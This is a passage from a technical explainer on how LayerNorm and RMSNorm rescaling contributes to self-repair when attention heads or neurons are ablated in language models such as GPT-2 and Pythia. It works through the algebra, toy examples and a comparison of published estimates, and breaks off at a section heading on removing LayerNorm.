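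In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated vectors are usually close to right angles, so the third row is a reasonable baseline. Removing a component with a fifth of the stream's length changes the divisor by only 2% in that case. Larger changes require the component to align with the stream, which Rushing and Nanda think is common. They suggest that when a head strongly promotes the correct next token, other components are probably promoting it too, so the head's output points partly along the stream.

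### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Mean and resample ablation put another vector, c′, in place of c. The squared length of the new stream is

|u + c′|² = |u|² + 2 u·c′ + |c′|²

With zero ablation, the last two terms vanish. A resampled output is typically about as long as the original, but it comes from an unrelated text, so there is no particular reason to expect it to align with the current stream. The mean output is usually shorter than a typical individual output, because differences between texts partly cancel in the average.

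The next table gives the rescaling factor for two components from the previous table. The mean output has length 1 and the resampled output has length 2, and both are at right angles to the rest of the stream.

| Replacement | Original at right angles | Original partly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.021 | 1.091 |
| Mean | 1.015 | 1.085 |
| Resampled | 1.000 | 1.066 |

Under resample ablation, the new vector is about as long as the old one, so the stream shortens only because the new vector is less aligned with the rest of it. This fits the earlier measurements in Pythia-160M, where the divisor shrank less often under resample ablation than under zero ablation.

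The choice of ablation method matters more for some heads than for others. Rushing and Nanda found one last-layer head in GPT-2 small for which zero ablation changed the divisor much more than the other methods did, and another for which all three methods had similar effects. The effects can be similar when most of the change comes from lost alignment, as in the second column of the table. Rushing and Nanda advise either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm during the ablation.

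### From the divisor to the logit

Let w be the correct token's row of the output matrix, with the gain folded in. Ignoring the bias for now, the token's logit is L = w·x / S, and the component's direct effect is ℓ = w·c / S. The replacement's direct effect, measured with the original divisor, is ℓ′ = w·c′ / S.

If nothing else in the network changes, the logit after the ablation is

L′ = w·(x − c + c′) / S′ = g(L − ℓ + ℓ′)

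Subtracting L gives the equation that Rushing and Nanda derived:

L′ − L = (g − 1)L + g(ℓ′ − ℓ)

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit. The second is the change in the component's direct effect, which the smaller divisor also amplifies. The derivation concerns a last-layer head in a model whose attention heads and MLP work in parallel, so no later component can respond to the ablation.

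Subtracting the change in the direct effect, ℓ′ − ℓ, leaves the self-repair, which is (g − 1)(L − ℓ + ℓ′). For zero ablation, where ℓ′ is zero, this becomes

self-repair = (g − 1)(L − ℓ)

The repair thus depends on everything the other components contribute to the logit, and it can be large even if g is close to one. Suppose the logit is 15, the component contributes 0.5, and g is 1.02. The repair is 0.02 × 14.5 = 0.29, or 58% of the direct effect, so the logit falls to 14.79 instead of 14.5. Since nothing downstream has changed, the hidden fraction is also 58%.

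The logit falls only if the component's share of the logit is larger than the fraction by which its removal shortens the stream, or ℓ/L > 1 − 1/g. Here the component supplied 3.3% of the logit, and removing it shortened the stream by 2%. If removing it shortened the stream by more than 3.3% (g > 1.034), the logit would rise. Rushing and Nanda show a last-layer head in Pythia-160M whose zero ablation shortens the stream by around 5%. With the same L and ℓ, a 5% reduction would raise the logit to 15.26, and an experimenter might conclude that the component had been harmful.

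In the extreme case, a component points exactly along the residual stream and supplies the same share of every logit as of the stream's length. Zero-ablating it only shortens the stream, and LayerNorm undoes this by rescaling, so the output doesn't change, however large the component's direct effects were.

The same algebra applies to direct logit attribution, a common method for estimating a component's importance from ℓ alone, using the stored divisor. The estimate exceeds the loss under a recomputed divisor by (g − 1)(L − ℓ). For attention heads in GPT-2 small, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the two measures differed by about 49% of the average effect, and by 0% in a version without LayerNorm.

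### A raw logit and a gap between two logits

The 58% figure depends on where the logit scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. The softmax turns logits into probabilities using only the differences between them, so adding 100 to every logit changes no probability. But if the output matrix added 100 to every logit, the correct token's logit would start at 115 and the apparent repair would be 0.02 × 114.5 = 2.29. Of that, 2 would be an equal rise for every token, which doesn't affect the model's prediction.

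Rushing and Nanda avoid this problem by shifting the logits so that they average zero across the vocabulary, and TransformerLens can build the same shift into the output matrix. A logit of 15 is then 15 above the average token's. But nearly all of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are implausible at any point in a text, so a comparison with the average token is weak evidence of whether the model still prefers the right answer to a plausible wrong one.

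That preference depends on the difference, or gap, between the two answers' logits, so the formula keeps its form. If the gap is G and the component contributed d to it, zero ablation gives a repair of (g − 1)(G − d). Suppose the closest rival has a logit of 13 and the component contributed nothing to that logit.

| | Correct token's logit | Gap to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 15 | 2 |
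| Component's contribution | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After removal, divisor frozen | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| After removal, g = 1.02 | 14.79 | 1.53 |
| Repair | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Repair as a share of the contribution | 58% | 6% |

The rival's logit rises too, from 13 to 13.26, which cancels most of the correct token's recovery. If these were the only two plausible continuations, the correct token's probability would be 88.1% before the removal, 81.8% after it with the divisor frozen, and 82.2% after it with the divisor free.

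Rushing and Nanda give an example in which the effect on a gap is larger. When two logits differ by 10, a rescaling factor of 1.02 adds 0.2 to the difference, which they consider a nontrivial fraction of a head's direct effect. This figure is calculated from the original gap. If the head had supplied 1 of the 10, removing it would leave a gap of 9, and rescaling would add 0.18. But a gap of 10 means that one token is about 22,000 times as probable as the other, so a repair of this size mostly adds to the leading token's margin over tokens that were already very unlikely.

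If the component had supplied more than the whole gap, G − d would be negative. The rival would then be ahead, and a smaller divisor would widen its lead, as it did for John in the toy model.

### The final normalization as a temperature

Rescaling by a factor of g at the final normalization is equivalent to the temperature scaling described earlier, with the temperature divided by g. A factor of 1.02 lowers the temperature by about 2%, which makes the model slightly more confident but does not change which token ranks first.

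Rescaling can still change which token leads, because the LayerNorm bias is added after the division and its contribution to each token's logit does not grow with g. Suppose one token gets 2 from the stream and 1.05 from the bias, while another gets 3 from the stream and nothing from the bias. The first leads by 3.05 to 3. With a rescaling factor of 1.1, the second leads by 3.3 to 3.25. This can only happen when the bias adds more to one of two closely matched tokens, and it cannot happen with standard RMSNorm, which has no bias.

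The confidence neurons described earlier act almost purely as temperature controls. Their ℓ is close to zero for every token, so the equation reduces to L′ ≈ gL. In GPT-2 small, they write almost entirely into about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* tested how much neurons' effect depends on the LayerNorm divisor by replacing their activations with their averages and measuring the change in prediction loss, first with the divisor free to change and then with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six confidence neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect.

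### Why earlier normalizations can do more

In GPT-2 and many other models, a normalization also precedes every attention layer and every MLP. Removing a component from an early layer therefore rescales the input to every layer after it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* notes that this lets each component affect almost every later one. The effects need not be uniform.

Rescaling can change the model's answer even when the later layer is linear, because the layer reads a normalized copy of the stream but adds its output to the unnormalized original. Suppose that after a removal the stream holds 5 for Mary and 3 for John, and that a later layer would add 1.9 for John if its divisor were frozen at its value from before the removal. Mary would lead by 5 to 4.9. If the smaller divisor makes that layer's output 10% larger, the layer adds 2.09 and John leads by 5.09 to 5.

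MLP neurons are nonlinear, which makes the changes more uneven. For example, a simplified neuron might output the amount by which its input exceeds 0.95, or zero otherwise. With an input of 1, its output is 0.05. If rescaling raises the input by 10%, the output triples to 0.15. A neighbouring neuron with a threshold of zero would increase its output by only 10%, so the next layer receives a different pattern.

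Rescaling can also change which position an attention head attends to most, because each position in the text has its own divisor. A head scores each position by taking the dot product of the current position's query vector and the scored position's key vector, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If an ablation affects two earlier positions differently, their keys grow by different factors, so the common-factor rule does not guarantee that their scores keep the same order. Suppose the scores would be 4 and 3.9 with the divisors frozen, and rescaling enlarges only the second key, by 5%. The second score becomes 4.095, and the head now attends more to the second position.

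Normalization can supply all the nonlinearity a small network needs. In *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, a network with layers three units wide learned to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral, using normalization as its only nonlinear step. Linear layers alone could only have divided the points with a straight line. The result doesn't show that language models use normalization this way. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* argues that they make little use of it, since GPT-2 models predict text almost as well after fine-tuning without LayerNorm.

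Some evidence suggests that rescaling affects later components during ablations. When Gong and colleagues froze the divisors in their replayed runs, the average change in importance among heads not known to be backups fell below zero, so the known backups stood out more clearly.

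## How much self-repair LayerNorm accounts for

The algebra gives the repair that follows from a known change in the divisor, but only experiments can show how much of the self-repair in real models comes from that change. The researchers who discovered self-repair attributed it instead to some components taking over the function of others.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first example of self-repair came from the sentences about Mary and John, a task called indirect-object identification. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes these sentences and identified three heads, called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads copied the name instead. According to McGrath and colleagues, Wang's team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero and so might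 lead a network to develop backup components.

McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and recorded how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's top token.

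In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more. Later MLPs, which normally lowered the top token's score, also lowered it less. When McGrath and colleagues removed layers near the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The compensation also grew with the size of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation from prompt to prompt.

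Some of that 70% could be rescaling. McGrath and colleagues calculated direct effects with the RMSNorm divisor fixed at its value in the forward pass, which could mean either the intact run or the ablated run. If they used the ablated run's divisor and it was smaller, every later layer's direct effect would have grown by the same factor, and this growth would be included in the total as compensation. In their examples, though, layer 20's effect grew substantially while those of most other attention layers barely changed. A common factor can't produce that pattern, so layer 20's output must have changed.

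### The first measurement of the divisor's share

Rushing and Nanda also expected later heads and MLPs to do nearly all the repair. They ablated single heads on ordinary text, usually a million tokens from the dataset used to train the Pythia models. In one test, they froze the outputs of all later components and compared the results when the final LayerNorm divisor could change with the results when it was frozen too. Changes in the divisor alone recovered a significant part of the lost logit.

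The percentages reported earlier for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M measure how often the divisor shrank, not by how much. The conditions were also favourable, because Rushing and Nanda picked this head for showing the effect well and kept only the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On those tokens, the head's output is more likely than usual to point along the residual stream.

To estimate the divisor's share more generally, they divided each head's self-repair into three parts:

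- changes in the direct effects of later heads
- changes in the direct effects of later MLPs
- whatever remained, which they attributed to LayerNorm

Every direct effect was calculated with the original divisor, so the remainder is the effect of the final normalization. The effect of rescaling in earlier layers is counted as part of the later heads' and MLPs' contributions.

The divisor's share of self-repair also depends on the head's layer. The divisor accounts for all the self-repair of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, but other components may also compensate for an earlier head. In Llama-7B, for example, a single neuron in the final MLP repaired 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many such neurons lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, much like the MLPs that McGrath and colleagues described.

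### What the 30% figure means

Rushing and Nanda's best-known result is their estimate of about 30% for LayerNorm's contribution, but they describe this figure in different ways. In the introduction, they say LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair. In the results, they give the figure as a share of the head's direct effect. In the discussion, they say LayerNorm accounts for at most roughly 30% of self-repair.

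The share of a head's direct effect that LayerNorm restores differs from the share of self-repair it accounts for. If a head contributes 1 logit and removing it lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.4, self-repair is 0.6 logits. If the divisor supplied 0.3 of those logits, it restored 30% of the direct effect but accounted for 50% of the self-repair. The percentages would match only if self-repair restored the whole direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda found that it usually doesn't.

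For each token, the calculation divides the repair from LayerNorm by the head's direct effect, then sets negative results to 0% and results above 100% to 100%. It then averages the results across tokens. Without these limits, tokens with tiny direct effects would dominate the average. For example, rescaling a logit of 15 by a factor of 1.02 adds roughly 0.3, which is 30% of a direct effect of 1 but 3,000% of a direct effect of 0.01.

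The limits can change the answer considerably, as four invented tokens show.

| Token | Repair as a share of direct effect | After applying the limits |
|---|---|---|
| A | −60% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 20% |
| D | 400% | 100% |
| Average | 90% | 30% |

The lower limit raises the average by discarding cases where rescaling made the loss worse, and the upper limit lowers the average by reducing the values where rescaling overcorrected. The 30% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of the lost logits that rescaling restored.

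An appendix to the paper suggests another reading, in which the LayerNorm repair was larger than the head's direct effect in about 30% of cases. If rescaling did little in the other 70%, the average after applying the limits would still be about 30%. Overcorrection would then be frequent, many losses would go unrepaired, and the typical token would not recover a third of its loss. Rushing and Nanda call the figure a "directional metric" and advise against treating it as precise. It is good evidence that rescaling matters for the correct token's logit, but weak evidence of how much it matters for any particular head.

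### Gradients can hide a component too

Some methods use gradients to estimate a component's importance without ablating it. They measure how quickly a logit would fall if the component's output began to shrink. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that ordinary gradients include the compensating change in LayerNorm's divisor, and so underestimate the component's importance.

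The size of the underestimate follows from the formulas in the previous section. With L as the logit, ℓ as the component's direct effect, x as the stream and c as the component's output, the gradient estimate of the loss is

ℓ − L (x·c) / |x|²

If L is 15, ℓ is 0.5, and the component supplies 2% of the stream's length in the stream's own direction, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. This is close to the loss of 0.21 in the earlier example with a free divisor. The paper proposes treating the divisor as a constant, which removes the second term and gives a corrected estimate of 0.5. The corrected estimate is a better measure of what the component contributed, though it predicts the effect of removing the component less well.

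### Freezing every divisor in GPT-2 small

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues returned to the name movers with conditional co-ablation, a method for finding backup heads. It ablates each candidate head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and scores the head by how much its effect grows. A head that matters only after the name movers are gone gets a high score. The method measures effect as the squared change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities.

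Removing the name movers may shrink the divisors and make every surviving head more influential, so rescaling could make heads that are not backups look like backups. The frozen-divisor runs described earlier tested this possibility. To check the method, Gong and colleagues applied the recorded divisors to an otherwise intact run and reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

| | Divisors free | Divisors frozen |
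|---|---|---|
| Average growth in effect, eight known backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
| Average growth in effect, other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |
| Detection score (AUC) | 0.941 | 0.983 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Eight backups and 133 other heads form 1,064 such pairs, so freezing the divisors cut the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 63 to about 18.

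The backups kept about 81% of their growth, but the other 19% isn't the share of the model's performance that rescaling restored. The score squares each effect, so if a backup did almost nothing in the intact model, keeping 81% of its squared effect means keeping about 90% of the effect itself. The score also covers changes across the whole vocabulary, not just the margin between the two names.

The margin gives a separate check. It fell by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57 to 2.29, although the name movers had directly contributed 2.52. About 2.24 logits, or 89% of their contribution, had therefore been restored.

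| Contribution to the margin | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |

The other heads restored slightly more than the known backups did, mainly because they no longer contributed negatively to the correct name. Gong and colleagues calculated each column with that run's own final divisor, so the changes include some rescaling. But a common positive factor can't triple the backups' contribution or turn the other heads' contribution from negative to positive.

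Rescaling by the final divisor could also explain half of the 2.24-logit recovery only if removing three heads had almost halved the length of the stream. If g is the rescaling factor and we ignore the small effect of the LayerNorm bias, the margin with the final divisor frozen would be 2.29 / g, so g would have to be almost 2. With a more plausible factor of 1.05, rescaling would supply about 0.11 logits, or 5% of the recovery.

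Gong and colleagues also tested the backups directly by removing the name movers and holding the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. In this task, then, later components did most of the repair, as Wang's team and McGrath and colleagues had supposed.

### Rescaling as a rival explanation

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues addressed the same question in their study of dose, the strength of the signal left in a component. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried most of the true-or-false verdict. They then changed the signal in these core neurons and measured a later neuron's contribution to the verdict before and after, calling the increase recruitment.

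They wanted to rule out the objection that the later neuron hadn't changed at all. Changing the core also changes the final divisor, so the same output from the later neuron would have a different effect on the logits. If E is the neuron's original contribution and only the divisor changes, its new contribution is gE, an increase of (g − 1)E. An appendix to the paper derives three predictions from this formula.

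| If only the divisor changed | What Ahmad and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| A contribution could not change sign, because g is positive | Neurons that had opposed the verdict came to support it |
| A g above one would make an opposing neuron oppose the verdict more | Opposing neurons were recruited even where g was above one |
| The change could not exceed \|g − 1\| times the original contribution | This limit was at most 4.5% of the recruitment |

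They measured g in three of their four models, using 50 pairs of true and false statements for each. It ranged from 0.890 to 1.157, so in some cases the divisor had grown. The strongest evidence comes from neurons whose values changed sign. On true statements at the largest dose, one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B went from −2.86 to +4.08, and one in Gemma-2-9B went from −1.42 to +1.22.

The 4.5% comes from the Qwen neuron. Its contribution rose by 6.94, while g was 0.890, so rescaling could explain (0.890 − 1) × (−2.86) = 0.315 of the rise. The dose was −7, well outside the natural range of signals. At a dose of −1, which gives the core the value it has on the opposite statement, the largest share rescaling could explain was 0.6%. In half of the 12 cases Ahmad and colleagues list, the change in the divisor would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

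Their limit may be too low for a frozen-scale comparison, because it applies the rescaling factor only to the neuron's original contribution. A smaller divisor also amplifies whatever the neuron adds after the intervention. In Llama-3-8B, one neuron's contribution rose by 0.21, from −0.04 to 0.17, at a dose where g was 1.157. With the original divisor, the final value would have been about 0.147, so rescaling accounts for 0.023 of the rise, or 11%. That is more than twice the published limit, but the neuron itself still accounts for most of the rise. As with Rushing and Nanda's remainder, neither calculation covers rescaling in earlier layers.

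### Why the 4.5% does not apply to deletion

A swap replaces the core neuron's signal with the opposite signal, so the stream doesn't necessarily get shorter. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10, and a neuron writes a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, pointing one way for true statements and the opposite way for false ones. The midpoint between the two signals is zero, so a dose of 0 is the same as deleting the neuron's output.

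| Dose | Neuron's output | Length of the stream | Rescaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | 2 | 10.20 | 1.00 |
| 0 (deleted) | 0 | 10.00 | 1.02 |
| −1 (swapped) | −2 | 10.20 | 1.00 |
| −3 (more than swapped) | −6 | 11.66 | 0.87 |

When a neuron's output is at right angles to the rest of the residual stream, deleting it shortens the stream, so LayerNorm amplifies what remains. A full swap leaves the stream's length unchanged, and a stronger reversal lengthens it. Real neurons are rarely at exactly right angles to the stream, so the measured scaling factors followed this pattern less closely. On true statements, the stream grew longer as the dose increased in Gemma and Qwen but kept shrinking in Llama.

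Ahmad and colleagues draw the same distinction. They accept that rescaling occurs when experimenters delete components, and they would keep a frozen-divisor control for such experiments. Their 4.5% therefore doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but it shows that later neurons can change their contributions for reasons other than rescaling.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree with Gong and colleagues about how backups behave. Conditional co-ablation looks for dormant heads, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that the response is always present. Of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven responded linearly to the signal, each contributing more as it weakened. Such a head can still favor the correct name in the intact model, for example by contributing 0.2 at full signal and 0.3 at none.

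Results from Gong and colleagues partly support the smooth account. When they weakened the name movers by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the average size of the backups' outputs rose almost linearly, by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. The outputs were measured before the final division, so that division can't have caused the increase.

### Deletion measured on the gap between two names

Gupta and colleagues' results can be compared more directly with Rushing and Nanda's, because they also deleted heads and isolated the effect of the final divisor. In each of six Pythia models, they zero-ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to reduce the gap between the two names by about 0.8 logits. They averaged the results over 2,000 prompts.

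| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Total repair | Repair from final divisor | Divisor's share of contribution | Divisor's share of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.120 | 15% | 14% |
| 1B | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.045 | 6% | 4% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.028 | 4% | 4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.065 | 7% | 16% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.049 | 6% | 18% |

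The final divisor supplied less than a fifth of the repair in every model. It restored more logits at 410M than at 12B, but its share was highest at 12B because the other sources of repair were much weaker there. For instance, heads that had been suppressing the correct name restored 0.58 logits at 410M but only 0.08 at 12B.

The final divisor alone hides about 12% of the frozen-scale loss at 2.8B, 2% at 6.9B and 8% at 12B. In the three smaller models, other components had already closed nearly all of the gap or overshot it, so there was little or no such loss left to hide.

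Gupta and colleagues also held the main backup heads and the suppressing heads at their intact outputs after the ablation. In four of the six models, the gap then fell by more than the contribution removed. In the other two, the remaining sources of repair restored about 9% and 34% of that contribution. Those sources included MLPs and other heads as well as the divisors, so the test doesn't isolate rescaling, but it suggests that rescaling alone couldn't have preserved the gap.

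The divisor can also increase the damage. As Gupta and colleagues ablated more heads in GPT-2 XL, the final divisor's contribution peaked at 0.21 logits, then turned slightly negative beyond about 140 heads. Either the residual stream's norm had grown, or the wrong name was outscoring the correct one on enough prompts that a smaller divisor widened the gap.

### Reconciling the estimates

| Study | Intervention | What the percentage measures | Divisors included | Share from rescaling |
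|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of one head on ordinary text | Head's direct effect on the correct token, with limits at 0% and 100% | Final | About 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero ablation of three heads in GPT-2 small | Growth in the backups' squared effects | All | About 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapped or reversed signal in one or two neurons | Change in a later neuron's contribution to the verdict | Final | At most 4.5% |
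| Gupta and colleagues | Zero ablation of retrieval heads in six Pythia models | Contribution removed from the gap between two names | Final | 1% to 15% |

Rushing and Nanda's figure is the highest, probably because they measured the correct token's logit relative to the average token. Gupta and colleagues measured its lead over a plausible rival, and much of the recovery cancels in that difference. The ablation method doesn't explain the higher figure, because Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation, which generally changes the divisor less than the zero ablation Gupta and colleagues used.

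In the Pythia-410M results, the gap after the ablation would have been about 4.26 logits with the original final divisor. Rescaling added 0.12, which implies a factor of about 1.028. If the correct name's own logit were 15, the same factor would add about 0.42 to it. That increase would be 53% of the contribution removed, compared with 15% for the gap. The logit of 15 is an assumption and the factor comes from averages, but the example shows that the same change in the divisor can produce a large or a small estimate, depending on whether the logit or the gap is measured.

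The choice of tokens probably widens the difference. Rushing and Nanda selected the tokens on which each head had its largest direct effects, while Gupta and colleagues averaged over every prompt in their test set. The limits at 0% and 100% also make the 30% figure hard to compare with a simple ratio of averages.

In these experiments, the final divisor explains only a small part of self-repair when experimenters measure the logit gap between two plausible answers. It matters more when they measure a single token's logit. Rescaling in earlier layers is harder to separate from backup. Experimenters could estimate its contribution by repeating the ablations in models that run without LayerNorm, such as those released with *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, because these models have no divisor that could change after an ablation.

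## Where the normalization sits, and models without it

Most of the self-repair experiments used models that normalize the residual stream before each block (an attention layer or an MLP) and once more before the output matrix. Some newer models also normalize each block's output, or normalize only that output. Where a model normalizes determines which of the remaining parts grow when one is removed, and by how much.

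### Four positions

In these formulas, x is the residual stream and f is the block.

| Position | Stream after the block | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the block | x + f(Norm(x)) | GPT-2, Llama 3.1 |
| After the addition | Norm(x + f(x)) | The original transformer of 2017 |
| On the block's output | x + Norm(f(x)) | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Before the block and on its output | x + Norm(f(Norm(x))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, GLM-4 |

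The original transformer divides the residual stream itself. If removing a component shortens the stream, the next normalization scales it back to full length, and the remaining components, now larger, stay in the stream for every later layer. GPT-2 divides only the copy that each block takes as input, so the remaining components in the stream keep their size until the final normalization.

OLMo 2 applies the division to each block's output rather than its input, and also normalizes the queries and keys inside attention (QK-norm). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the two changes together made training more stable. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists the same "reordered" RMSNorm for OLMo 3. It lists RMSNorm without that label for Qwen3.5, which suggests that Qwen3.5 keeps the usual position before each block.

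Papers name these arrangements inconsistently, so the formulas are a safer guide than the names. *Peri-LN* (2025) groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, although OLMo 2 does not normalize a block's input. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls OLMo 2's arrangement Post-Norm, the usual name for the 2017 design, and explains the difference in a footnote.

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, give a mathematical reason for normalizing outputs. An output norm limits the length of the vector each block adds, so the size of the stream's entries grows at most in proportion to the number of layers. When a model normalizes only the inputs, the upper limit on that size grows exponentially with depth, even if training penalizes large weights. A stream that grows quickly consists mostly of its latest additions, so removing an early component would have little direct effect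 on the final divisor.

In some models, QK-norm adds another shared divisor. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes how OLMo 2 and 3 normalize the queries of all the heads in a layer together, before splitting them among the heads. Zeroing one head's query before this step would therefore enlarge the other heads' queries and sharpen their attention. Other models avoid this by normalizing each head's queries separately. The more common ablation zeroes a head's output after this step, so it doesn't affect the queries in that layer.

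### Compensation inside a block

An output norm can compensate for a missing head much more strongly than a final norm can. Suppose an attention block has eight heads, whose outputs each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The block's output then has a squared length of 8, and the norm rescales it to a fixed length R by multiplying each head's output by R/√8. If an experimenter removes one head, the squared length falls to 7 and the multiplier rises to R/√7. The outputs of the other seven heads grow by a factor of √(8/7), or about 1.069, and the block still adds a vector of length R.

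Without the output norm, the missing head changes only the length of the whole stream. Suppose the block's output supplies 5% of the stream's squared length and is at right angles to the rest, as in a ten-layer model whose twenty blocks all write equally long outputs at right angles to one another. The head then supplies 0.625%, and removing it makes the final norm scale the stream by 1/√0.99375, or only about 1.003.

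The difference is larger when one head dominates the block.

| Removed head's share of the block's squared length | Growth of the block's other heads, with an output norm | Growth of the whole stream, with only a final norm |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.069 | 1.003 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.013 |
| 90% | 3.16 | 1.023 |

In the last row, removing the head that contributes most of the output more than triples the output of the others. If those heads carried little useful information, the norm would replace the missing output with amplified noise, and the measured loss would partly reflect that noise.

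How much of a loss this rescaling hides depends on what the other heads contribute. If each of the eight equal heads adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, the block adds 4. Removing one head lowers the logit by 0.5 if the output norm's divisor is frozen. If the divisor is recomputed, the remaining heads add 3.5 × 1.069 = 3.74, so the loss is 0.26 and 48% of it is hidden. The hidden fraction approaches 50% as the number of such heads grows. If all eight outputs pointed in the same direction, the other seven would grow by a factor of 8/7 and the norm would hide the whole loss.

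Unlike the final norm, an output norm can also change which answer has the highest logit, because it enlarges one block's output without changing the rest of the stream. Suppose the eight heads add nothing to John's logit, and the rest of the stream contributes 9 to Mary's logit and 12.6 to John's.

| | Intact | Head removed, output norm frozen | Head removed, output norm free |
|---|---|---|---|
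| Logit for Mary | 13 | 12.5 | 12.74 |
| Logit for John | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Mary minus John | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.14 |

The free output norm puts Mary ahead again. The common-factor rule still holds among the seven surviving heads, but not between them and the rest of the stream. If those heads had favoured John, the same growth would have made the damage worse.

Zeroing the whole block removes this compensation, because no other heads remain for the norm to enlarge. Subtracting the head's contribution after the norm also removes it, because the division has already happened. In both cases, the final norm still responds to any change in the stream's length.

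Mean ablation needs similar care. The average of a block's outputs is usually a shorter vector than an individual output, and an output norm rescales it to full length. Replacing the whole block's output with its average before the norm therefore inserts a much stronger signal than replacing the normalized output with its own average.

These figures come from the formulas. In real models, the heads' outputs differ in size and are not orthogonal, so the growth could be larger or smaller.

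The position of the normalization also affects how to read some earlier results. Among the models in which Ahmad and colleagues measured the final divisor, Gemma-2-9B has output norms, which their limit on rescaling does not cover. But a positive divisor cannot reverse the sign of a neuron's contribution, so their main conclusion about that model stands.

### Neurons that act through the divisor

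Freezing the divisor isolates a component's direct contribution to a particular answer, but it hides the effect of any component that works mainly by changing the divisor. The confidence neurons described earlier are the clearest example. They write in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero, so removing them while the scale is frozen has little effect on the logits.

For example, suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and a confidence neuron adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. The stream's length becomes 11.18. If one token's logit is then 4 higher than another's, zeroing the neuron widens the gap to 4.47. With the scale frozen, the gap would stay at 4 and the neuron would seem to do nothing.

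The narrower gap is useful because the model is sometimes wrong. If these are the only two plausible tokens, the neuron raises the prediction loss by about 0.007 when the leading one is correct and lowers it by about 0.47 when the other is correct. The neuron therefore reduces the average loss if the model is wrong on more than about 1.4% of such predictions.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* reports this kind of hedging in GPT-2 small. The researchers took 100 passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one, so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. During the second copy, they capped one confidence neuron at its average activation in the first. The entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. Its activation also fell when the researchers disabled an attention head that detects repeated text, which means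 that the neuron responds to repetition in the input.

Training penalizes large weights, but these neurons keep unusually large ones, so the neurons are probably useful to the model. The same paper found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which suggests that they are not specific to one model.

In the free-and-frozen comparison described earlier, the share of a neuron's effect that depends on the divisor is one minus the ratio of the frozen effect to the free effect. Neither measurement alone can identify a confidence neuron, so a frozen-scale comparison is most informative alongside an ordinary ablation.

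Freezing can also increase or reduce a loss. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes models in which a few entries of the stream are extremely large and make up much of the divisor. The experimenters zeroed four of these entries at the input to every full-attention layer, then tested how well the models could find answers in text. In the 340-million-parameter model, the average score fell from 28.9% to 4.5% with ordinary normalization, but only to 15.2% with the divisor frozen at each edited input. Under ordinary normalization, amplifying the remaining entries had evidently caused part of the drop.

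In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, the ablated score was 28.9% with ordinary normalization and 22.3% with the frozen divisor, so the amplification helped in that model. Reporting only the frozen results would understate the damage to the smaller model and overstate it for the larger one.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

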